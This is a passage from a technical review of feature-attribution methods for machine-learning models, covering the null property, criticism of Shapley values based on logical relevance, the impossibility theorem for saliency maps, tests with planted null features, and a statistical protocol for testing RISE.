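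- If $X_2 = X_1^2$ and the outcome is $X_1^2$, then $X_2$ adds no information to $X_1$. A linear model still predicts worse without it, so $X_2$ is conditionally null but not risk-null.
- If $X$ determines $M$ and $M$ determines the outcome, then $X$ is conditionally null once $M$ is known, yet changing $X$ changes the outcome.

Another of their examples is wrong as printed. In it, $X_1$ is a fair coin toss, $\epsilon$ is an independent toss, $X_2$ is the exclusive-or of the two, and the outcome is $X_1$. They claim that $X_2$ is marginally null but not conditionally null. However, $X_1$ already determines the outcome, so $X_2$ adds no information once $X_1$ is known, and it is null in both senses. Setting the outcome to $\epsilon$ instead gives the result they intended.

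They also state the null property for causal Shapley values, whose masked score is the model's expected output when someone sets the kept features from outside, $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. If setting feature $j$ never changes this score, whichever other features are also set, then feature $j$ has a causal Shapley value of zero. The lemma's displayed formula requires only that $E[f(X)\mid do(X_j = a)]$ be the same for every value $a$, which is not enough. For the exclusive-or of two fair coin tosses, this expectation is always 1/2, yet each feature's causal Shapley value is $-1/4$ at the input $(1,1)$. The proof uses the stronger condition and is correct.

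A feature with a zero score may still change the output, because its effects can cancel out. Raskutti and colleagues present this as a limit on what one can conclude from a zero score. They don't present it as evidence that cancellation is frequent, but they know of no general condition that rules it out.

They credit four measures with "exact identification", meaning that the measure is zero if and only if the feature has null importance in the relevant sense. For LOCO this is true by definition, since the risk-based null is that LOCO's exact value is zero. The same is true of partial dependence, which averages the model's output over the other features, because its null is a flat average curve. For $f = x_1x_2$, the curve for $x_1$ is flat whenever $x_2$ is independent of $x_1$ and has mean zero, although the model uses $x_1$. Mutual information has a more substantial guarantee, since it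 is zero exactly when a feature and the outcome are independent.

The fourth measure, MinShap, replaces the Shapley average with the smallest difference over all groups. Its guarantee assumes that a feature that adds nothing to one group adds nothing to any larger group. Under that assumption, a feature's MinShap value is zero exactly when it adds nothing to the group of all other features. Occlusion gives zero under the same condition, so both sheep would get zero from MinShap too. When the simulated outcome depended on products of features, the assumption failed and MinShap gave every feature zero, because no feature added anything without the feature it was multiplied by.

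A feature may also score zero because the network's output is flat at the input being explained. Raskutti and colleagues used plain gradients to explain a network's classifications of ten images of the digit 0, the five it classified most confidently and the five it classified least confidently. For the images it classified correctly, the gradient maps were close to zero everywhere because the network's output had saturated. Integrated gradients, which are computed along a path from a baseline to the image, still gave large values on the same digits.

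### Minimal sufficient reasons

Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors have argued that Shapley values are unfit for explaining models because they give credit to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) sets out this criticism and proposes a replacement.

Relevance can be defined in terms of logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their values in the input guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A minimal sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is dropped. A feature is irrelevant if it occurs in no minimal sufficient reason.

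Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, describe a classifier with three on/off features. It returns 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1. For the input $(0,0,1)$ it returns 0. The value $x_1 = 0$ guarantees this result, but the values of $x_2$ and $x_3$ together do not, so feature 1 is the only minimal sufficient reason, and features 2 and 3 are irrelevant.

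For the SHAP scores, the masked score is the average output over all inputs that agree with $(0,0,1)$ on the kept features:

| Features kept | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| Feature 2 | 1/4 |
| Feature 3 | 1/2 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 1/2 |
| Any group that includes feature 1 | 0 |

Feature 3 makes a difference only when feature 1 is missing, so its Shapley value is

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac13\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac38\right) + \tfrac16\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\right) = \tfrac1{12} \approx 0.083.$$

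The null axiom holds here. Feature 3 is not null, because keeping it raises the average output from 3/8 to 1/2. Irrelevance depends on which values guarantee this prediction, not on the average outputs that the null axiom concerns.

Being null and being irrelevant do not imply each other. For $f(t) = t(1-t)$ with input 1 and replacement value 0, the single feature is null because the output is 0 at both values, but it is relevant because other values of $t$ change the output. An irrelevant feature, which the model ignores everywhere, is null under fixed or marginal replacement, but not under every replacement rule.

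SHAP can give a score of 0 to a feature that determines the output by itself. Suppose a model with two on/off features returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it returns 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$ and $-1/2$ when $x_2 = 0$. At the input $(1,1)$, feature 1 determines the output and feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 3/4 with neither feature kept, 1 with feature 1 kept, 5/4 with feature 2 kept, and 1 with both kept. Keeping feature 1 therefore raises the average by 1/4 in one case and lowers it by 1/4 in the other, so its SHAP score is 0, while the irrelevant feature 2 gets 0.25. With a fixed replacement value of 0, the irrelevant feature still scores higher, with 1 against 0.5 for feature 1. Létoffé and colleagues report similar results for continuous models, so the problem is not limited to discrete outputs.

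Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for every number of features from three upwards, there are Boolean classifiers in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero SHAP score. Their lower bound on the number of such classifiers is weak. It covers only about 0.4% of all Boolean functions with four features, and the share shrinks rapidly as features are added. But the effect already appears in rules as simple as "$x_1$ or $x_2$". At the input $(1,0)$, $x_1 = 1$ guarantees the output, so feature 2 is irrelevant, yet its SHAP score is $-1/8$. For any given input, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score in 4 of the 14 non-constant Boolean functions of two features.

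### Corrected SHAP scores

The critics accept Shapley's axioms and blame the masked score. They replace it with

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and take the Shapley values of $v_a$ as corrected scores. These are zero exactly for the irrelevant features. Suppose feature $i$ is irrelevant and $S\cup\{i\}$ is sufficient. This set contains a minimal sufficient reason, which leaves out $i$ and therefore lies within $S$, so $S$ was already sufficient. Adding $i$ never changes $v_a$, and its score is zero. If $i$ is relevant, it belongs to some minimal sufficient reason, and adding it last changes $v_a$ from 0 to 1. Keeping more features can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so no negative difference can cancel this one.

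The corrected scores are $(1,0,0)$ for the three-feature classifier and $(1,0)$ for the two-feature model. They also handle redundancy and cancellation. If each region of the sheep photograph is either shown or hidden, each sheep gets 1/2 and the sky gets 0. Both features of an exclusive-or also get 1/2.

The scores do not, however, show the sign or size of effects. A region that lowers the probability of "sheep" from 0.99 to 0.51 still counts as irrelevant if changing it never alters the predicted class, whatever the other regions contain. For models with numerical outputs, the user has to choose a tolerance, and a set of features counts as sufficient if fixing their values keeps the output within that tolerance of the original.

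Checking sufficiency over all possible inputs is too slow for complex models, so Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, check it only on a sample, which may be the training data. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates the scores from random orders of the features. A feature that is irrelevant on the sample gets exactly zero, as does a null feature, but a relevant feature may also get zero by chance.

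The sample can still cause a feature the model ignores to receive a positive score. For example, if every row of a table has a different customer number and the tool requires exact matches, no other row shares the customer's number, so the number alone counts as sufficient. Literal conditional averages fail on sparse data for the same reason.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features chosen by SHAP and nuSHAP on ten tabular datasets and on handwritten digits, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and 0 on the digits. Their conclusion that the two tools have essentially no correlation is too strong for iris. Low overlap also doesn't show which tool is right. They treat the disagreement as further evidence against SHAP, but that follows only if SHAP should measure logical relevance.

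One reply is that SHAP and the corrected scores measure different things. SHAP measures how knowing a feature's value shifts the expected output, while the corrected scores measure whether the value helps to guarantee the prediction. In "$x_1$ or $x_2$" at $(1,0)$, learning only that $x_2=0$ makes an output of 1 less likely, so a SHAP score of $-1/8$ for $x_2$ is reasonable. A corrected score of 0 is also reasonable, because $x_1=1$ guarantees the output without any help from $x_2$. Raskutti and colleagues take this view of feature importance in general, treating its different senses as different scientific questions and not as rival estimates of one quantity.

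Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate part of this reply. They quote a claim from an early paper on Shapley explanations that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero, and they argue that an irrelevant feature has no influence. The claim holds if "influence" means an effect on the average output. But the examples refute a common reading of the scores, that a SHAP map shows which feature decides the output. In the two-feature model, the only feature that decides the output gets zero.

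### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user can learn from an attribution how the model behaves when one feature changes slightly. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$, where $X$ is drawn from a baseline distribution. It is linear in their sense if, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal replacement satisfy both conditions. SHAP with conditional fill-in does not, because for $f = x_1$ it can assign a nonzero attribution to $x_2$.

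Two assumptions concern the setting:

- The feature can take a range of values around the input, and the baseline has some probability outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

The proof needs only models that depend on a single feature $j$. For these, the two properties force

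$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)],$$

and every other feature gets zero. Now choose any behaviour near $x_j$ and any target value for $\phi_j$. Changing the model outside the neighbourhood moves the average $E[f_j(X_j)]$ without affecting the chosen behaviour, so some model has both. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and still have identical saliency maps.

Two functions from the discussion of noise illustrate this, with input 1 and baseline 0. The function $t(1-t)$ gets an attribution of 0, although its output changes when $t$ moves away from 1. A step at 0.5 gets an attribution of 1, although its output is flat around the input.

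Suppose a user looks at the map and decides whether the model is sensitive to small changes in the feature. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all insensitive models, and the sensitivity the lowest over all sensitive ones. The user must respond in the same way to identical maps, so

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin toss that ignores the map achieves 1. The same bound applies to deciding whether raising the feature would raise the output.

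This is a worst-case result, and it does not hold for every class of models. If all the models in the class are linear, most attribution methods identify them. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the models $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. If the baseline average of $x$ is 0 and that of $x^n$ is between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. Their statement of the result omits the condition on the average of $x$, but some such condition is needed, because with $n = 2$ and the baseline fixed at 0.87, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time.

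Their experiments used eight datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect with the attribution. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some simple tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. In the sensitivity test, a feature counted as important if changing it made the output vary more than changing 80% of comparable features did. The results therefore concern how the methods rank weak and strong effects, and provide little evidence about features with no effect.

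Giving up completeness would not avoid the theorem. Occlusion and Banzhaf values are not complete, but with a fixed replacement value they give the same attribution, $f_j(x_j) - f_j(b_j)$, to a model that depends on one feature. Even the total Sobol index with on/off masks can't distinguish single-feature models that have the same outputs at $x_j$ and $b_j$, because the masked scores contain only those outputs. Its two-way guarantee applies to $g$, whereas the theorem concerns $f$ near the input. Plain gradients do answer the question for small enough changes, but how small the changes must be depends on the model's curvature.

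The theorem is consistent with the null property: a feature that the model ignores everywhere still gets zero from SHAP with marginal replacement and from integrated gradients. The locally flat models that get non-zero attributions in the proof all depend on the feature elsewhere. An exact non-zero attribution from either method therefore proves that the model uses the feature for some inputs, though not necessarily for inputs near the one explained.

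Suppose a user declares a feature used whenever its attribution is not zero. The user is never wrong about a model that ignores the feature, so the specificity is 1. The sensitivity is 0, because the feature gets zero attribution in some models that use it. The sum is 1, the same as for a user who never declares any feature used, so by the theorem's measure this rule is no better than guessing. But the measure is based only on the worst case, so it does not reflect the many models where the attribution is non-zero and the user's conclusion is certain.

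For a feature that scores zero, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the changes that matter to the user. To test whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, one can alter the watermark in various ways, leave the rest of the X-ray alone and compare the outputs. This answers the question directly for the changes tried, without an attribution method.

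## Testing the null property on real networks

Testing whether a method gives null features zero requires a feature known to be null. Nobody knows which features an ordinary trained network uses, and running every possible mask to find out is impractical. Researchers instead change the input or the network so that some part of the input can't affect the output. Most of these tests date from 2022 to 2024 and use convolutional networks, so they are better evidence about the methods than about current models.

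### Patches optimised to have no effect

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, left a trained image classifier unchanged and optimised the input. They placed two patches on an image of random noise. Patch $a$ raises the score of class A. Patch $b$ raises the score of another class, but must not affect the score of class A. If $g_A$ is the score of class A with the listed patches present, the optimisation penalises

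$$\big(g_A(a,b)-g_A(a)\big)^2+\big(g_A(b)-g_A(\emptyset)\big)^2.$$

Two terms are enough because patch $b$ can only join patch $a$ or an image without patches.

They generated 1,000 such images and measured how much attribution each method gave patch $b$ when explaining class A. Lower is better.

| Method | Score for the null patch |
|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation (searches for a mask of fixed area) | 0.047 |
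| GradCAM | 0.135 |
| IBA (replaces hidden features with noise) | 0.211 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.452 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 |
| Plain gradient | 0.835 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 |

This score makes more sense as the null patch's attribution divided by that of the patch that matters, so that 1 means the method gives both patches equal attribution. The paper describes it as the null patch's share of all the attribution, but by that definition FullGrad would have given everything to the null patch and nothing to the patch that matters.

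Extremal perturbation, the only method in the table that masks the input itself, did best overall but badly when the image contained only one patch. Khakzar and colleagues compared its map for the class that the patch activates with its map for a class that the patch doesn't affect. The patch's prominence in the two maps correlated at 0.759, compared with 0.050 for GradCAM. A mask of fixed area has to keep some part of the image, and the patch was the most distinctive part.

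Khakzar and colleagues say that their framework guarantees a null patch, but the optimisation only makes the two penalties small. The penalties also compare the whole patch with no patch, so single pixels inside it may still affect the network's score. A method that hides pixels one at a time can therefore give them non-zero saliency without violating the null property. Integrated gradients is guaranteed to give zero only to features that never affect the network's output, whatever the input, so its 0.534 doesn't contradict its axioms either.

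### Networks built by hand

Another approach is to train a network on data designed so that only certain features determine the label, but the network may not use all of those features. In one dataset from *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), objects in the centre and at the edge of the image both determined the label, yet a network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Raskutti and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulations by applying nearly all their methods to the formula that generated the data, instead of a trained model.

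Zhang and colleagues set every weight of their network by hand. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. It counts the pixels of several fixed colours and reports the most common one. To recognise the colour $(R,G,B)$ in a pixel $(r,g,b)$, it computes

$$C=\max\big(0,\; I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big),$$

where $I_R(r)$ is 1 if $r=R$ and 0 for any other whole number. $C$ is therefore 1 only if all three values match. The images contain coloured patches on a background of colour $(20,20,20)$, which the network doesn't count.

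They measured precision, the share of a method's total attribution that falls on pixels the network uses, and recall, how fully the method highlights those pixels. A method failed if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was below 0.5. This standard is lenient because a method with perfect recall needs a precision of only 1/3 to reach 0.5, so it can pass with two-thirds of its attribution on unused pixels.

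LIME failed the test when the Felzenszwalb algorithm divided the image into superpixels, but passed with Quickshift and SAM. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so when a superpixel crosses the edge of a patch, background pixels receive credit too. Extremal perturbation found the pixels that supported the class, but its precision was low because its masks also included other pixels.

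Occlusion and integrated gradients failed the test when the replacement value was black and passed when it was the background colour. Occlusion has the null property, so it probably failed because filling pixels with black changed the network's output. Zhang and colleagues built a version of the network that responds erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, and in that version a background pixel is not null under a black fill. When the fill is the background colour, hiding a background pixel doesn't change the image, so it is easy for a method to give that pixel zero.

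Results from the erratic version also cast doubt on the deletion and insertion tests that researchers often use to rank methods. Zhang and colleagues ranked the methods by each test and by agreement with the pixels the network uses. The correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.61 with the well-behaved network to 0.47 with the erratic one for deletion, and from 0.42 to 0.02 for insertion.

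### Networks that cannot see part of the image

Cutting connections guarantees that some inputs have no effect at all on a score, and it leaves a fairly ordinary trained network. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid. They passed each photograph through the network's convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classifier, so the score for the top-left photograph couldn't depend on the other three. They made 2,000 maps per method for VGG11 and ResNet18, two convolutional networks, and measured the share of positive attribution in the correct quarter of the grid.

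Occlusion did well, but RISE with 1,000 masks did poorly. RISE's maps were well placed for about half the images and noisy for the rest. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports the same pattern on VGG19, a larger network. Both papers attribute RISE's poor results to masks that show null regions together with the part that matters. The formula without a subtraction is another cause, because it gives null pixels the average masked score. If a map has 0.9 throughout the correct quarter and 0.7 in the other three, the correct quarter gets only 30% of the attribution, compared with 25% in a uniform map.

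Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied GradCAM and related methods, which mostly use a network's internal activations instead of masking the input. They fixed some weights of a VGG16 network at zero so that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows couldn't affect its output, then trained it on ImageNet. It still classified 66.5% of images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction. Each test image showed two objects of the same class, one of them in the bottom 54 rows.

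Each map's score is its size in the unseen area divided by its size over the whole image, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared values. On images assembled from ImageNet photographs, the average score, multiplied by 100, was 22.7 for GradCAM, 51.7 for EigenCAM and 0.0 for HiResCAM. A uniform map would score $100\sqrt{54/224}\approx 49$, so EigenCAM did slightly worse than a map with no information. GradCAM gives each internal activation map a single weight and applies it at every position, including positions that the rest of the network can't use. HiResCAM weights each position separately. Occlusion would give exactly zero to any square inside the unseen area.

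GradCAM does much worse here than on the optimised patches, possibly because Taimeskhanov and colleagues' unseen area showed another object of the same class, whereas Khakzar and colleagues' null patch activated a different class. When Rao and colleagues repeated a class in the opposite corner of their grid, GradCAM highlighted both copies. A planted null feature is therefore a harder test if it looks like the evidence the network uses.

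### Irrelevant sentences in prompts

Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced FeatureSHAP in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*. The method splits a programming prompt into meaningful pieces, removes some of them, and measures how similar the language model's new output is to the original. To test it, they inserted sentences such as "Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves using sonar echoes that humans cannot perceive" at random positions and kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed exactly the same.

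The FeatureSHAP experiments used GPT-4.1-nano and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder to write and summarise code. In the reported results, FeatureSHAP consistently gave the inserted sentences negligible scores and did better than random scores and scores from another language model.

But their filter shows only that the zebra sentence has no effect when the rest of the prompt is present. When the other pieces are missing, the sentence may be the only text left, and removing it would probably change the output. A non-zero Shapley value for the sentence could therefore be correct.

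Their settings may also make the test too easy. They set the share of randomly sampled combinations to 0, which presumably leaves only prompts with one piece removed. The filter has already ensured that removing the inserted sentence leaves the output unchanged, so similarity is as high as possible when the sentence is absent. If the score is the average similarity with a piece present minus the average with it absent, the sentence must rank last or tie for last. To test the null property for Shapley values, the filter would have to compare outputs with and without the sentence for many combinations of the other pieces.

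### Scores that differ from zero by chance

A finite run may not give a feature the value that a proof predicts, even when the feature is certainly null. Paired sampling gives such a feature exactly zero, but the proofs for methods that average random masks concern expected values.

The size of the error is easiest to calculate for RISE under total invariance, where the map is just a multiple of the average mask. The attribution of region $i$ is

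$$S_i=\frac{f(x)}{pN}\,K_i,$$

where $K_i$ is the number of masks that keep the region. If each of $N$ independent masks keeps it with probability $p$, $K_i$ has a binomial distribution with variance $Np(1-p)$. The standard deviation of the attribution is therefore

$$\frac{f(x)}{pN}\sqrt{Np(1-p)}=f(x)\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

With $f(x)=0.9$, $p=0.5$ and $N=4{,}000$, the attributions scatter around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many masks. RISE's interpolated masks vary less than on/off masks, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.0095.

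Centred RISE gives exactly zero under total invariance, but not when other features change the output. For a null region with independent on/off masks, the standard deviation of its score is about

$$\frac{\sigma_g}{\sqrt{Np(1-p)}},$$

where $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the masked scores. In the photograph of two sheep and sky, $\sigma_g$ is 0.35, so with 4,000 masks the sky's score has a standard deviation of 0.011. A null region's score is therefore noisier when other regions have large effects.

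### How rescaling turns noise into a picture

Rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 for display also magnifies this scatter. Suppose a classifier returns 0.9 for every masked version of an image with 64 regions. With 4,000 masks, the RISE attributions typically run from about 0.87 to 0.93. On a fixed scale from 0 to 1, this map looks almost flat. After rescaling, one region has the hottest colour, another the coldest, and the rest are spread between them.

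Using more masks doesn't make the stretched map any flatter. With 400,000 masks, the values differ by a tenth as much, but stretching magnifies the differences ten times as much. Interpolation gives neighbouring pixels similar mask values, so the noise forms smooth blobs about the size of a grid cell, which can look like objects or parts of objects.

Repeating the run with fresh masks is a useful check because the blobs would move, but a summary of the agreement between runs can be misleading. For example, the stability index of Sengupta and colleagues is $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average absolute change per region between two sets of masks. The unstretched noise map has $\Delta\approx 0.016$ and a nearly perfect index of 0.98. Stretching lowers the index to about 0.81 without changing the map's information. If the software reuses one set of masks, the index is exactly 1 with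 or without stretching.

### Exact zeros from an L1 penalty

As in MASE_Sparse, a penalty on absolute values can set small attributions to exactly zero. The lasso, a linear fit with this L1 penalty, minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(g(m^{(k)})-\phi_0-\sum_i\phi_i m_i^{(k)}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|\phi_i|.$$

Moving $\phi_i$ away from zero costs $\lambda$ per unit. For independent masks and a large sample, the first small step reduces the error by $|c_i|$ per unit, where $c_i$ is the covariance between the region's mask entry and the score. If $|c_i|\le\lambda$, the step isn't worth its cost and the attribution stays at exactly zero. Otherwise,

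$$\phi_i=\operatorname{sign}(c_i)\,\frac{|c_i|-\lambda}{p(1-p)}.$$

A penalty on squares doesn't produce exact zeros in this way, because the first small step costs almost nothing.

In the sheep photograph with $p=1/2$, each sheep has a covariance of 0.1. With $\lambda=0.01$, the lasso gives each sheep 0.36 instead of 0.4 and almost always gives the sky exactly zero. But it also gives zero to a region whose average effect is 0.03, because it sets every effect below $\lambda/(p(1-p))=0.04$ to zero. If the masks always keep or remove the sky together with one sheep, the lasso may give all of that sheep's credit to the sky and zero to the sheep, since crediting either one gives the same objective value. Whether a region receives zero therefore depends on the penalty and the masks as well as the model.

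A method also needs enough model runs to assign the zeros to the right regions. Karakaya and Ercetin treat each masked run as a message that carries a limited amount of information. Five regions can be chosen from 64 in about 7.6 million ways, so identifying the right five takes about 23 bits. If a classifier returns only "sheep" or "not sheep", each run provides at most one bit, so no method can reliably identify all five in fewer than 23 runs. Noise and interactions usually raise the number of runs needed well above 23.

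Karakaya and Ercetin simulated 12 features, two of which had an effect, and added noise to the outputs. Trying all 66 pairs recovered the right two with fewer runs than the lasso needed, and ordinary least squares needed the most. Even this comparison favours the lasso, because it was set to return exactly two features, and a person explaining a real model doesn't know how many features matter.

They also explained a simulated model that responds only to the face in a photograph, using 300 runs. The maps followed the face when the photograph had few superpixels, but became noisier as the number of superpixels approached 300. They interpret this as a limit on the information available. But the experiment used ridge regression, so it shows where that procedure fails, and a better one might recover more from the same runs.

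### A test protocol

The protocol below tests centred RISE with independent on/off masks on a photograph divided into 64 regions. It needs no access to the classifier's weights.

1. Place the photograph on a larger canvas beside a strip that is also cut into 64 regions. Put a copy of the main object in the strip. The code cuts off the strip before it sends each image to the classifier, so every region in the strip is null.
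2. Draw 4,000 masks for all 128 regions with $p=0.5$, run the classifier on each and calculate the attributions.
3. Redraw the strip's mask entries 999 times and recalculate the strip's attributions, using the same classifier outputs. Each time, record the largest absolute attribution among its 64 regions.
4. Use the 950th smallest of these 999 values as the threshold. Flag every region of the photograph whose attribution exceeds it in absolute value.
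5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a different perturbation distribution, such as $p=0.9$.

Step 3 needs no extra model runs because the classifier never receives the strip. Taking the largest of 64 values matters because the photograph also has many regions. With an ordinary 5% threshold for each region, about three of 64 null regions would exceed it by chance.

The threshold corresponds to a p-value that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends for testing explanations,

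$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of null values at least as large as the observed one}}{B+1},$$

where $B$ is the number of null values, here 999. That paper takes its null values from altered models, for example with random weights. This tests a different claim, because a network with random weights still responds to its input. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) uses a closer relative of step 3. It changes a property such as an animal's fur colour, then shuffles the pairing between the property's values and the model's outputs 10,000 times to see how large an effect arises by chance.

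*Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) also calculates p-values for salient regions, in models that take graphs as input. It assumes Gaussian noise in the input features, so its p-values account for that noise and not for the error from drawing a limited number of masks for one fixed input.

Suppose two of the photograph's 64 regions contain sheep, either sheep is enough for a score of 0.9, and the other 62 regions are null. The protocol then gives approximately these values:

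| | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attribution of each sheep | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Expected attribution of each null region | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold | 0.037 | 0.016 |

Both sheep are well above the threshold in both runs. At $p=0.5$, a region with a true average effect of 0.05 would exceed the threshold nearly 90% of the time, but one with an effect of 0.02 would exceed it only about 6% of the time. Researchers should therefore report a region below the threshold as having no detected effect, and state what size of effect the run could have detected.

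The second distribution reveals effects that cancel under the first. For example, both regions of an exclusive-or have an expected attribution of zero at $p=0.5$ but $-0.8$ at $p=0.9$. Changing the fill colour as well would reveal the effects of regions that happen to match the first colour.

The strip's attributions before any redrawing can be used to check the rest of the software. If they often exceed the threshold, some step is moving attribution between regions. Smoothing the finished map can cause this, and so can interpolated masks, which give the strip some of the attribution that belongs to the neighbouring part of the photograph. This check misses leakage between regions in the middle of the photograph, so a careful tester would repeat the run with the main object close to the strip.

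One more model run can check the regions that neither distribution flagged by hiding them all at once. If they are all null, the output stays the same. In a photograph of ten sheep where any one is enough to keep the score at 0.9, each sheep has an average effect of only 0.0016 at $p=0.5$. That is too small to distinguish from chance with 4,000 masks, so the protocol would flag none of the sheep, but hiding every unflagged region would lower the score to 0.1.
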